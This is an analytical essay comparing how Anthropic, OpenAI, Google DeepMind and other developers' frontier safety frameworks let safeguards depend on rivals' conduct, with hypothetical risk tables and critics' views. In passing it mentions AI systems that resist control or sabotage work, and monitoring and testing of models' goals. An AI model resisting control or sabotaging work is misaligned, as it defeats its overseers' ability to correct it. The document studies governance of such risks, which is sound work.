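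That reason is less convincing than it looks, because a model can be publicly available as an online service while its weights remain secret. A rival's weaker security makes theft easier, but until somebody steals the rival's weights, Google's security may still keep thieves from getting a dangerous model.

Version 3.0 also lets Google DeepMind treat its security as adequate if it matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risks. This allows the company to go below its own recommended level, and the framework doesn't say that the comparison must be with the best-protected model.

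The company did not list rivals' models among the factors in reviewing deployment safeguards for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The rule about matching other models' security still applies to these models. Leaving rivals' models out of the deployment review makes sense because part of the danger comes from the company's own internal use of such a model.

Version 3.1 keeps these conditions and extends them to new "Tracked Capability Levels", which cover harm that is significant but not severe. It also raises the recommended security for models that cross the misuse thresholds from level 2 to "2+", with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced outsiders. As before, Google DeepMind may adjust the recommended level if a model is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. In July 2026, version 3.1 was still the latest on Google DeepMind's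 list.

The company does not seem to have explained why it dropped the "may depend" wording. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. They described its new threshold for manipulation, its approach to AI systems that resist control and its more detailed risk assessments, but did not mention the deleted words. The company added two sentences to the post for version 3.1, neither about rivals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a team member at the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the higher security standard and the earlier thresholds, but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. That criticism is especially relevant to the conditions about rivals, which require Google to judge its competitors' safeguards as well as its own.

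### The clauses against the six questions

The table includes version 3.1 because its narrower conditions took over from the 2025 clause.

| Question | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way does it move safeguards? | Down | Down, or possibly up | Down |
| What triggers it? | One careless developer, or a forecast of one | Others in the field not adopting similar protocols | Similar models with weaker safeguards or security |
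| Who checks? | Anthropic's executives and board | Not specified | Google's internal reviewers |
| Is there a floor? | None stated | None stated | Risk must be acceptable, but rivals' models affect that judgement |
| Must its use be public? | Yes, if Anthropic amends the policy | Not specified | Not specified |
| Does it reward careful rivals? | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly |

Anthropic's clause is the easiest to trigger, since a forecast about a single developer is enough, but it also has the clearest procedure. It may also imply a minimum standard, because the footnote concerns only the extra safeguards for models that cross a threshold. The weaker ASL-2 standard, which applied to all of Anthropic's models, would presumably have stayed in force.

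Checking the trigger could have been difficult even between two companies following their own frameworks. For models that could help novices make biological weapons, Anthropic required security against organised criminals, corporate spies and most insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended only level 2 security for a similar capability, because the people such a model would help most were unlikely to be skilled thieves. A Google model at that level might therefore have lacked "equivalent" measures by Anthropic's standard. Google also wrote that its actual security might exceed its recommendations, so Anthropic couldn't have determined from the framework alone whether the measures were equivalent. It would then have had to decide whether the difference posed a serious risk to the world.

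From September 2025 until Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026, the two companies' conditions could also have reinforced each other. If Anthropic had lowered its security because of a careless third company, Google DeepMind could have cited that change to justify lowering its own. Neither company had promised to reverse such a change if the other restored its safeguards.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's clause came closest to offering rivals a reason to be careful, because "may depend" could mean that the company would adopt strong protections if others did. But a rival considering level 4 security needs to know that Google will follow, and "may" doesn't commit Google to doing so. The public-goods argument supports a firmer promise. Google DeepMind could have promised to reach level 4 by a fixed date once certain competitors had made the same promise, with an outside inspector checking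 that each company complied. No company would then have had to pay for level 4 while thieves could still steal from a competitor with weaker security.

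## 2025: OpenAI's marginal risk clause and rival models as a baseline

Two months after Google DeepMind wrote that its use of its own framework might depend on the rest of the field, OpenAI gave itself a similar option with more conditions. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on April 15, added a "Marginal risk" section that was not in the 2023 version. It covers what OpenAI may do if a rival has a dangerous model with poor safeguards.

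Version 2 covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical model could open up new ones. By severe harm, OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt development until it has specified them.

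### When OpenAI may lower its safeguards

The clause applies when another frontier developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that this could make severe harm much more likely and limit how far its own safeguards can reduce the risk. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires "in that capability area".

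OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 footnote in two ways. The rival must already have the model, so a forecast isn't enough. The clause also applies separately to each area of risk, so a rival's weak biology safeguards give OpenAI no grounds for weakening its cybersecurity safeguards.

The trigger is still broader than the reasoning behind it. It includes models that a rival has developed but not released, which outside attackers can't use unless someone steals them. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only releases. Both models also have to be over the same threshold, but they don't have to be equally capable. If a rival's model barely reaches the High threshold and OpenAI's is far above it, an attacker could gain a lot by switching to OpenAI's.

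OpenAI doesn't explain what would count as rigorous confirmation. It could test a rival's released model, but companies find it hard to judge even their own. Williams and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 while still working out whether the model needed them. Safeguards are harder to judge from outside. OpenAI could see whether a rival's model refuses dangerous requests, but not how closely the rival monitors its users.

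Some rivals also publish very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, despite a commitment to share its results. A missing report doesn't prove that the safeguards are poor, so if OpenAI took "rigorously" seriously, it would find the most secretive rivals the hardest to cite.

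Even after confirming the facts, OpenAI may lower its safeguards only on three conditions:

1. It assesses that doing so would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to validate this claim.

OpenAI judges the first condition itself and doesn't define "meaningfully". An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, makes a recommendation, but the final decision works as it did in the 2023 version. The second condition would at least alert rivals and the public, but OpenAI wouldn't have to describe the safeguards it was dropping or name the careless rival. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI didn't promise to press for regulation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised to restore its safeguards if the rival improved.

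The clause also covers Critical models. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would consider releasing one if a rival had already released a similar model, and the clause does allow this under the three conditions. This is most worrying for AI self-improvement, because one company's uncontrolled model doesn't make a second one safer. Google DeepMind left rivals out of its deployment review for models with this capability, but OpenAI's clause covers all three areas.

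### A second route with fewer conditions

Rivals' models can also influence OpenAI's decisions through section 4.2 of the framework, which doesn't include the three conditions. Under that section, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk by considering the model's capabilities, the possible harms, the safeguards themselves and the baseline risk from other companies' models. The group assesses that baseline by reviewing the other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and "any public evidence" of how well their developers guard them.

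Suppose that one filter would block 99 percent of dangerous requests but slow the product down, while a faster one would block 90 percent. If OpenAI had required the first and switched to the second because a rival had no filter, the marginal risk clause would require it to confirm the facts, meet the conditions and announce the change. But OpenAI has never set a required percentage, so the group could decide under section 4.2 that 90 percent was sufficient now that the rival's model was available, and OpenAI would have no adjustment to announce.

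On a more charitable reading, section 4.2 only lists what the group should look at, and the clause limits what OpenAI can do in response. The framework doesn't explain how the two sections relate. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, including any decisive context. That should include a rival's model if it was decisive, but OpenAI may summarise or redact these disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety.

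Rivals have less influence on whether a model counts as High. OpenAI compares a model's help with AI research to what its own researchers could do in 2024, a fixed baseline like the 2021 one for biological weapons. A fixed baseline can still be lenient. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that with a 2021 baseline for AI research, OpenAI would already have been very close to the threshold in April 2025.

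The Preparedness Framework was still in use a year later. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union. The new document's deployment rule doesn't mention competitors, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in the accompanying announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

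### The same increase from two baselines

Whether an increase in risk seems meaningful depends partly on how OpenAI measures it. Suppose AI from other developers carries a 1 percent yearly chance of severe harm, and a careless rival then releases a model that raises it to 5 percent. OpenAI's model would add 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards and 0.5 with looser ones.

| | Before the rival's release | After the rival's release |
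|---|---|---|
| Risk from everyone else | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Total with OpenAI's full safeguards | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| Total with OpenAI's looser safeguards | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| Increase in percentage points | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Increase as a share of the total | 36% | 8% |

Looser safeguards add 0.4 percentage points in both cases, or about one extra catastrophe every 250 years. But as a share of the total, the increase falls from 36 percent to about 8 percent, only because the rival has made the world more dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating such increases in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. OpenAI doesn't specify which measure it would use.

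This example leaves out the best argument for the clause because it assumes that looser safeguards at OpenAI add 0.4 points whether or not the rival's model exists. In practice, some attackers would use the rival's model anyway, so looser safeguards might add only 0.1 or 0.2 points. That would be a reason to think that loosening does less harm, unlike the fall from 36 to 8 percent, which comes from dividing by a larger number. The increase could also be more than 0.4 points because, as Williams and colleagues point out, someone could use two models with slightly different strengths to do more harm than either would allow alone.

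Suppose OpenAI and four other developers all have the same clause. Each adds 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards, so the total after the careless release is 5.5 percent. They then loosen their safeguards one after another.

| Developers that have loosened | Total risk | Latest increase as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | |
| One | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| Two | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| Three | 6.7% | 6.3% |
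| Four | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Five | 7.5% | 5.6% |

Each developer adds the same 0.4 points, but each increase looks smaller than the last relative to the existing total. Anyone who accepted the first would find it hard to object to the fifth. Together, the five add 2 percentage points, half as much as the careless release they were responding to. The result would be worse if each developer added as much as a relative limit allowed. With a limit of 8 percent, ten successive increases would take the total from 5.1 percent to about 11 percent.

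*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger in general terms. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by using the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, each new model can look safe even as the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The paper found that developers were inconsistent in which baseline they used. It recommends that they state their choice and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it gets too high.

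A shared limit on total risk would also help. If the five developers had agreed to keep it below 6 percent, only one of them could have loosened its safeguards. But they would have needed to agree on which one, and on an estimate of the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that traditional risk management avoids part of the problem by comparing the risk before safeguards with the risk that remains after them. A company can make that comparison without knowing anything about its competitors.

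*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. OpenAI's clause avoids this problem because OpenAI can use it only if a rival already has the model.

### OpenAI's defence and the critics

OpenAI has said little in defence of the clause beyond the reasoning in the framework. It argues that its safeguards achieve less once a rival has raised the risk to the world, and that it would still be more careful than that rival. It doesn't mention cost or competition. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that OpenAI helped found, noted in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put companies at a disadvantage if competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. But Williams and colleagues report that the Forum also warned that companies'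 use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

The harshest criticism appeared in the article by Goldman and Kahn. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told them that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", but he was talking about the race to build AGI in general and didn't mention the clause. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause was an early sign of a race to the bottom and showed that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions.

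Two writers who had examined the whole framework, and who distrust OpenAI's leadership, were less critical of this clause. Mowshowitz thought it could create good incentives if everyone agreed on what counted as dangerous. A company would gain less from recklessness if its competitors could follow, and OpenAI would be drawing attention to the irresponsible behaviour. He wanted OpenAI to go further by naming the rival and explaining what it had done. He also warned that the clause would be easy to use as an excuse, especially when the rival was well behind, and thought OpenAI would probably be wise to keep its precautions anyway.

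In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman called the section good but doubted that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival. He thought the promise to announce the change and share evidence was better than nothing, and that it might make it easier for OpenAI to admit if its safeguards were ever inadequate.

Stein-Perlman also thought the framework was too weak to constrain OpenAI anyway, because a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk barely specifies how good the safeguards must be. If that is right, OpenAI may never need its marginal risk clause, because it could weaken its safeguards a good deal and still call them sufficient, without having to tell anyone.

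### Would "more protective" stop a race?

OpenAI's third condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, and it would prevent the simplest kind. Say each developer's safeguards are scored out of 100. If OpenAI and another company with the same clause both score 80 and a careless rival scores 20, the clause would let both careful companies drop to 21, but not below the rival's score. If every developer had this clause and followed it correctly, the lowest score would never fall. A race also couldn't start among equally careful developers, because none would have a less careful rival to cite.

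The condition does much less to keep the average up. If one company scored 20, all the others could drop from 80 to 21, and if it later dropped to 10, they could drop further. OpenAI would still have to conclude that such a drop didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, but it has set no minimum score that would rule it out.

Honest mistakes could also start a race between two careful companies. Suppose both companies' safeguards score 80, but each company underestimates the other's score by 20 points because some safeguards are confidential. If each then sets its own safeguards 5 points above its estimate of the other's, both drop to 65.

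| Step | What the company believes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI thinks its rival is at 60 | OpenAI drops from 80 to 65 |
| 2 | The rival thinks OpenAI is at 45 | The rival drops from 80 to 50 |
| 3 | OpenAI thinks its rival is at 30 | OpenAI drops from 65 to 35 |
| 4 | The rival thinks OpenAI is at 15 | The rival drops from 50 to 20 |

Each company believes throughout that it is the more careful one. Rigorous confirmation is supposed to prevent this, but it can do so only if companies can see each other's safeguards clearly. Mowshowitz worried that two labs might each claim the other was the reckless one, and proposed that a trusted third party compare them. OpenAI's model would have to be no more capable than the rival's, and OpenAI would have to take every precaution the rival took, plus others.

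That test is strict for good reason, because real safeguards don't have a single score. One company may train its model to refuse more reliably while another monitors accounts more closely, and it isn't obvious which protects more. The number of users matters too. If OpenAI blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests and a smaller rival blocks 90 percent, OpenAI has the better filter. But if OpenAI receives ten times as many dangerous requests, it lets through five times as many.

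The clause also seems unlikely to make a careless rival more careful. A credible threat to respond in kind can deter a rival in a prisoner's dilemma, but OpenAI wrote only that it "could" adjust its safeguards, so a rival might reasonably bet that it wouldn't. And a rival that later improved its safeguards would have no assurance that OpenAI would restore its own.

### Thresholds that rivals can move

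Other companies made their safeguards depend on rivals without writing a separate clause. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025 explicitly or implicitly used competitors' models as a baseline. The six were those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The last three, all from February 2025, include the comparison in the test of whether a model is dangerous at all.

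| Company | What the company looks for | Models it might compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Any model that could enable the same scenario |
| Microsoft | "Marginal capability uplift" over other tools and information | Models whose weights are currently available to download |
| Amazon | Material "uplift" beyond public research and existing tools | Possibly any available model |

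Meta's wording could have the largest effect. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if the catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Suppose a competitor releases a model that can carry out a devastating cyberattack from start to finish, and Meta then builds one that can do the same. Under a literal reading, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable the attack, so it doesn't reach the threshold and Meta doesn't have to stop developing it. If the two companies released their models on the same day, neither would be unique. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

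Under OpenAI's framework, a model in that position would still count as High or Critical, and OpenAI would have to meet its three conditions before weakening the safeguards. Under Meta's, the requirement would never have applied, so Meta would have nothing to confirm or announce. A baseline inside a threshold can therefore give a company more freedom than a clause that openly allows weaker safeguards, while attracting less criticism.

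Microsoft's comparison is easier to defend. Once anyone can download a model's weights, its developer can't recall them, and users can remove most of the safeguards. Microsoft can examine such a model directly instead of guessing what a competitor does in private. But the baseline still rises with each release and depends on other companies' decisions. If Meta concluded that a model wasn't uniquely dangerous and released the weights, it would become part of Microsoft's baseline. Williams and colleagues add that Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold. Weighing benefits might lead Meta to use fewer safeguards, which other companies could then cite.

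Anthropic's policy also made a similar comparison outside its footnote. As Stelling and colleagues quote it, the ASL-3 standard was meant to stop people from getting help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". If those tools included a rival's poorly guarded model, Anthropic's safeguards would have had to prevent less.

xAI is not among the six companies that Williams and colleagues identified. Its framework described the misuse it wanted to prevent in absolute terms, as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. That doesn't make it strict. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable". A draft of the framework had included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI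 released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. A company can weaken its commitments without any help from its rivals.

Relative standards can also make products safer. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. An AI developer that followed it would have to guard its models at least as well as the best comparable system. The AI frameworks instead let a developer compare its model with a poorly guarded one. Researchers who work with dangerous viruses also sometimes argue that one more laboratory adds little risk if several already handle the same virus, but they work under strict regulatory oversight.

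### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025 Stelling and five colleagues, all then at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, published an evaluation of twelve frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0, if the framework didn't mention the subject, to 100 percent. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups and another did it for governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

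The table combines their overall scores with the list of rival baselines compiled by Williams and colleagues.

| Company | Overall score | Uses rivals as a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Not listed |
| Meta | 21% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes |
| xAI | 16% | Not listed |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not listed |
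| Magic | 11% | Not listed |
| Naver | 10% | Not listed |
| Cohere | 8% | Not listed |

The median score was 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

The six frameworks with rival baselines took six of the top seven places. Longer and more detailed frameworks tend to score well and also have more room for exceptions, so the high ranks probably don't mean that such baselines are good practice. The scoring method also gives these provisions little weight. Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's score on the criterion of defining a risk tolerance, which accounts for about 2 percent of the total, partly because version 3.0 of its framework let the company cite competitors when deciding whether to deploy a model. They discuss the OpenAI and Anthropic clauses under another criterion, with a weight of about 3 percent,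 on whether a company's thresholds keep risk below the level it tolerates. OpenAI scored 25 percent on that criterion and Anthropic 10 percent.

Stelling and colleagues are more critical in their discussion than those weights suggest. They write that the OpenAI and Anthropic clauses tie standards to industry practice rather than to absolute levels of risk. They think companies may need some way to coordinate, because if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too.

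Several of the low scores are relevant to whether OpenAI could apply its clause properly. To judge whether an increase in risk is meaningful, OpenAI would need to know how much risk it is willing to accept, but no company had stated this as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI had put numbers on severe harm but not on how likely it could be. It scored zero for monitoring changes in outside risk, such as the growing abilities of attackers. It scored 10 percent for measurable standards for its deployment safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a model's refusals. Without such standards, outsiders would struggle to check a claim that OpenAI was still more protective than another developer.

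The evaluation covers companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. A company with good internal practices but a short framework would score badly, and one that broke detailed promises could score well. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, since it draws on practices that other industries took decades to develop. SaferAI also helped write the framework that came third, from G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Another rater, AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' conduct more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead.

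## February 2026: Anthropic makes its strongest commitments conditional

Anthropic's framework scored highest in that evaluation, but less than three months later the company replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. The old policy had committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, apart from an exception in a 2024 footnote about careless rivals. The new policy has no such general commitment and requires Anthropic to delay a model for safety reasons in only two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors do.

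### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argued that the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on every frontier developer, so one company can't reduce it alone. If a careful company paused development to build safeguards while others continued without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

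Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026). He didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Whether a pause by one company would make the world less safe depends on how much good that company does by staying in the race. Suppose other developers would create a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if Anthropic stopped. If Anthropic continues, its own models add 1 percentage point, but its research and lobbying make the other developers safer. If this work cuts their risk to 8 percent, the total is 9 percent and continuing is safer than pausing. If it cuts their risk only to 9.5 percent, the total is 10.5 percent and pausing is safer. Version 3.0 doesn't estimate this effect, and Anthropic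 has a large commercial stake in believing that it is big. The example also leaves out that one more strong competitor may push the others to hurry. In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a team usually made disaster more likely.

The argument also applies only to stopping development, which many safeguards don't require. A company can spend some money and computing power on good filters for its product and still keep up with the field. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it kept its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons regardless of what its rivals do.

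### Company plans and industry recommendations

For each capability threshold, Version 3.0 lists Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever other companies do, and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says the recommendations would keep catastrophic risk reliably low, but that "we cannot commit to following" them unilaterally.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
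|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known types of biological or chemical weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helps expert teams make new and far deadlier ones | Apply such protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with RAND level 4 security |
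| Has the opportunity to commit serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how Anthropic monitors them | Make a strong argument that the models will not sabotage anything in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automates or greatly speeds up top-tier research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and test the models' goals | Make a strong argument that covers attackers backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

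The two lists differ much more for the most dangerous capabilities than for the least dangerous. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation on known weapons, and its ASL-3 protections set a real minimum. For models that automate research, where the old policy was most demanding, Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it can't guarantee how safe they will be.

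Anthropic details its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals against which it grades itself. It calls these goals "not hard commitments", though it says it will try not to weaken them simply because it failed to meet them. Rivals can't learn from the roadmap what Anthropic will do if the work takes longer than expected.

In its industry recommendations, Anthropic asks for "strong arguments" because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. It conceded that developers might have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. It would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate, ideally under national regulation, with auditors or standards bodies doing so in the meantime. This arrangement is close to the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023.

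In its recommendations, Anthropic suggests that developers set their security according to the strongest attackers outside any credible safety regime. Members of the regime wouldn't have to defend their weights against each other, so joining could make security cheaper for all of them. This would reward cooperation directly, but only once somebody had created such a regime.

### Three scenarios

Anthropic's appendix "Commitments Related to Competitors" covers three scenarios, two of which concern "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

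| Scenario | What the evidence must show | Standard of evidence | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor will soon have one | Clear | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Strong | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
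| General upleveling | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Under the first commitment, Anthropic is to use its lead for safety work. If it is eight months ahead and needs five months to contain the risk, it can finish the work and still be three months ahead. If it needs twelve months, its rivals will catch up before it finishes, and it may resume development once it no longer believes its lead is significant. Armstrong and colleagues had reached a similar result, in which the size of the leader's lead limited how careful it could be.

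The commitment is harder to trigger than to end, because it begins only with clear evidence that no competitor is close but ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. A rumour about a rival's unreleased model might be enough to end it. A rival can also end it by speeding up its own development, although it might have done so anyway.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing would complement this one. If OpenAI decided that Anthropic was careful and close to AGI, OpenAI would stop competing, Anthropic's lead would grow, and Anthropic would have to keep delaying for as long as safety required.

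The second commitment is the matching clause that earlier frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lacked. If the relevant competitors are careful, Anthropic has to be at least as careful or wait. The clause also sets a minimum standard, because the competitors must be able to make a strong argument that they have contained the risk. Anthropic can't satisfy it by being slightly more careful than a careless company, which OpenAI's marginal risk clause might allow if the added risk were small.

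"General upleveling" is much weaker, but it applies to any model and takes effect if even one competitor has better safety measures. If OpenAI found a cheap way to block more attempts at misuse, Anthropic would have to try to match it. The cost condition excludes the measures for which reassurance matters most, such as the highest levels of security, because they are expensive. They may also cost Anthropic more than they would cost a larger company such as Google.

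Anthropic called all three commitments "necessarily high-level and limited" and warned that it would often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applied. It hoped the commitments might help avoid an accidental race to the bottom if other developers also prioritised safety and showed that they did.

### How one careless rival switches off the matching clause

The second scenario requires every relevant competitor to be careful. Suppose four rivals have or will soon have highly capable models, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of meeting the standard. The chance that all four meet it is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. In the other 59 percent of cases, at least one rival falls short and Anthropic has no obligation to match the rest.

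Anthropic also needs strong evidence that they meet it. The last column of the table assumes that Anthropic can get such evidence about a careful rival 70 percent of the time.

| Relevant rivals | All are careful | All are careful and Anthropic can tell |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 56% |
| Two | 64% | 31% |
| Four | 41% | 10% |
| Six | 26% | 3% |

These figures assume that the rivals act independently, which they probably wouldn't. A new law or a frightening accident might make all of them careful at once. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a law that makes all four meet the standard, and without it each has a 60 percent chance of meeting it. Each rival still has an 80 percent chance of being careful overall, but the chance that all four are careful rises from 41 to 56 percent. Regulation could therefore make Anthropic's promise more useful even if it didn't mention the promise.

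Having more rivals also weakens each one's incentive to be careful. In the assurance game with two developers, each developer's payoff was 4 if both were careful, 2 if both went fast, and 0 if it was careful alone. Suppose Anthropic goes fast whenever the clause doesn't bind it. If it has one rival and can see what that rival does, the rival gets 4 by being careful and 2 by going fast, so the clause gives it a strong reason to be careful. With three other rivals who are each careful 80 percent of the time, the clause binds Anthropic only 51 percent of the time when the first rival is careful. That rival's expected payoff from being careful falls to about 2.05, barely above the 2 it gets by going fast. If Anthropic also misses the evidence about each careful rival 30 percent of the time, the payoff falls to about 0.5.

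The assumption that Anthropic would otherwise go fast is harsh, since it might well be careful anyway. A rival that expected this would have good reason to be careful too, but its confidence would come from Anthropic's reputation and unconditional plans, so the clause would add little.

The clause binds Anthropic only if every leading developer is careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from it. Requiring only most of them to be careful would make the clause less fragile, but Anthropic would then risk losing ground to a careless company, which it rewrote the policy to avoid.

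A careless company can release Anthropic from its promise only if that company has a highly capable model or will soon have one, so a small developer well behind the frontier doesn't count. However, Anthropic doesn't define "soon", and the number of companies that qualify is likely to grow as the technology spreads.

### When none of the scenarios requires a delay

The appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay if it has a highly capable model, a competitor is close behind, and Anthropic can't show that all such competitors are careful. Anthropic's own plans still apply, and it must still publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the danger from its models and explaining whether the benefits justify the risks.

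Anthropic may use marginal risk in the report to justify going ahead. If it relies partly on this argument, and has concluded that AI systems like its own are creating a high absolute risk across the industry, it has to cover four more subjects:

1. How its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors.
2. How that comparison affected its assessment of the risk.
3. What benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier.
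4. What it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. This gives the outside trustees a veto, a stronger check than OpenAI's marginal risk clause provides. Anthropic must also assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, so it can't report only the smaller marginal figure.

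But the procedure governs how Anthropic justifies a decision and doesn't limit the risk. Anthropic doesn't have to show that the risk it adds is small, remain more careful than the rival it cites, or restore its safeguards if that rival improves. Whether the same release needs the extra approval also depends on which argument the executives use. Suppose they estimate that a new model would add a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, while other companies' models create a 1 in 50 chance. They need the trustees' approval if they defend the release mainly by saying that 1 in 1,000 is small beside 1 in 50, but they may not need it if they say that the model's medical benefits outweigh the added risk.

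The timing is also a weakness. A Risk Report covers models that the public can already use, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish one with each release. When it deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the earlier analysis. But the rule about the board and the trustees applies to Risk Reports, and Version 3.0 doesn't make clear whether they would have to approve such a release in advance.

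In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered the lack of a gate before deployment the most important omission, complaining that "You can just release things." That is slightly too strong, since the Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve relevant deployment decisions. But the officer is an Anthropic employee, and the policy no longer sets a general standard that a model must meet before the officer approves deployment.

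Mowshowitz also wrote that Anthropic would not delay a release if it tried and failed to match careful competitors. This is true of general upleveling, but in the second scenario, where all the relevant competitors are careful, Anthropic promises to delay until it has matched them. His other objection, that Anthropic might change its mind again, is harder to answer. The board can amend the policy after consulting the trustees, without their consent, so it could remove their veto over marginal risk arguments. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version before the day it takes effect.

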